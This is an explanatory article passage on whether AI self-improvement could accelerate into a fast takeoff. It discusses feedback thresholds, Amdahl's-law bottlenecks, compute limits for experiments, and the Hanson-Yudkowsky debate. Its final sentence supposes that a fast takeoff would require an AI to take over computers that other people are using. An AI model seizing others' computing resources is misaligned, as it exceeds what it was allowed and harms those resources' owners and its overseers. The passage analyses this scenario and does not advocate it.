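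Research effort may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI on internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that feedback wasn't strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration over this period, and almost no evidence about the next few years. Two of the economists work at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems. In a METR note (2026), they called their calibration a very loose first draft and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

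Crossing the threshold would only mean that each doubling takes less time than the last, which wouldn't by itself produce Yudkowsky's takeoff of weeks or hours. In the earlier table, a φ of 1.1 is above the threshold, but ten doublings still take 7.5 years if the first takes a year.

### When the bottleneck moves

Amdahl's law limits what an AI can gain by improving only one part, but a self-improving AI has no reason to stop at one. Suppose two modules each take half of its time. Making the first ten times as fast makes the whole only 1.8 times as fast. The second module then takes 91% of the remaining time, so making it ten times as fast speeds up the whole by a further factor of 5.5. After both upgrades, the AI is ten times as fast as at the start.

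The second upgrade is worth more because the AI has already made the first. An AI that could upgrade each of its parts in turn would therefore face no fixed limit on its improvement, and modularity would help it make those upgrades.

AI training has sometimes become much faster through many small improvements, without any single large breakthrough. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4% each.

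People did most of this work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to continue from a version that was already highly optimised, and AI agents have contributed little so far. METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that people had spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026) wrote *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* in response to researchers who say that AI contributes only the low-hanging fruit. They use the same image as the commenter in 2008, comparing an AI agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can't reach the higher branches, it soon runs out of apples. Recursive self-improvement depends on whether the apples it picks help to build a taller robot. A faster training program helps because it leaves more computing power for the next model. An agent that gets better at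 handling its files may help much less.

The steps that people still do at Anthropic are also getting easier to automate. The company found that automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. It also tested research judgement by taking 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asking models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

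That comparison makes the models look better than they are, because it covers only cases where the researchers had chosen poorly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The bottleneck of human judgement may ease, but it hasn't eased much yet.

### Parts that an AI can't upgrade quickly

Other bottlenecks could last longer. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training depends on two algorithms and AI can improve only one of them. If the costs of the two add up, overall efficiency A follows

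1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two algorithms. This is Amdahl's law in another form. If they start out equal, a 1% improvement in A₂ raises A by 0.5%. Once A₂ has become ten times as efficient, another 1% raises A by only 0.09%. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, unless AI also begins to improve the other algorithm.

A part can also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no rewrite can more than double its speed. The economists call the resulting temporary accelerations "growth spurts". These are a third possibility besides flatlining and exploding, and they seem likely because AI is much better at some parts of research than others. It does best where results are easy to check, such as the speed of a program, and less well where checking takes more resources, such as the design of a new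 kind of network. An AI could therefore keep getting better at optimising its own training without becoming much more capable at anything else.

Experiments may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. The economists cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on the final training of its products. A thousand AI researchers with enough processors for ten would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments, unless they could learn as much from smaller or fewer ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra research labour can replace computing, but Cunningham and colleagues consider their findings inconclusive.

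Robin Hanson, an economist who debated takeoff with Yudkowsky in 2008, had a more general reason for doubt. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he wrote that groups of tools often improve one another, but that such bursts usually run out quickly. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and early forms of video conferencing and linked documents in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better ones, but they didn't make it radically productive, even at improving tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

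Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure partly to weak recursion, meaning that too little of what the team produced improved its ability to produce more. The team's tools got better, but its members still had the same brains. Recursion would be stronger in an AI that improved its own algorithms. Many copies of it might supply the thousands of small insights by themselves, though they would still need computers to test those insights.

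An AI company can sell its models' work and use the money to buy more computers, which creates a second feedback loop. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. This loop could sustain an acceleration over several years, but it is slow by the standards of the 2008 debate. At that rate, the stock grows by about 2% a week. To take off within weeks, an AI would have to find nearly all its gains in better software or take over computers that other people are using.
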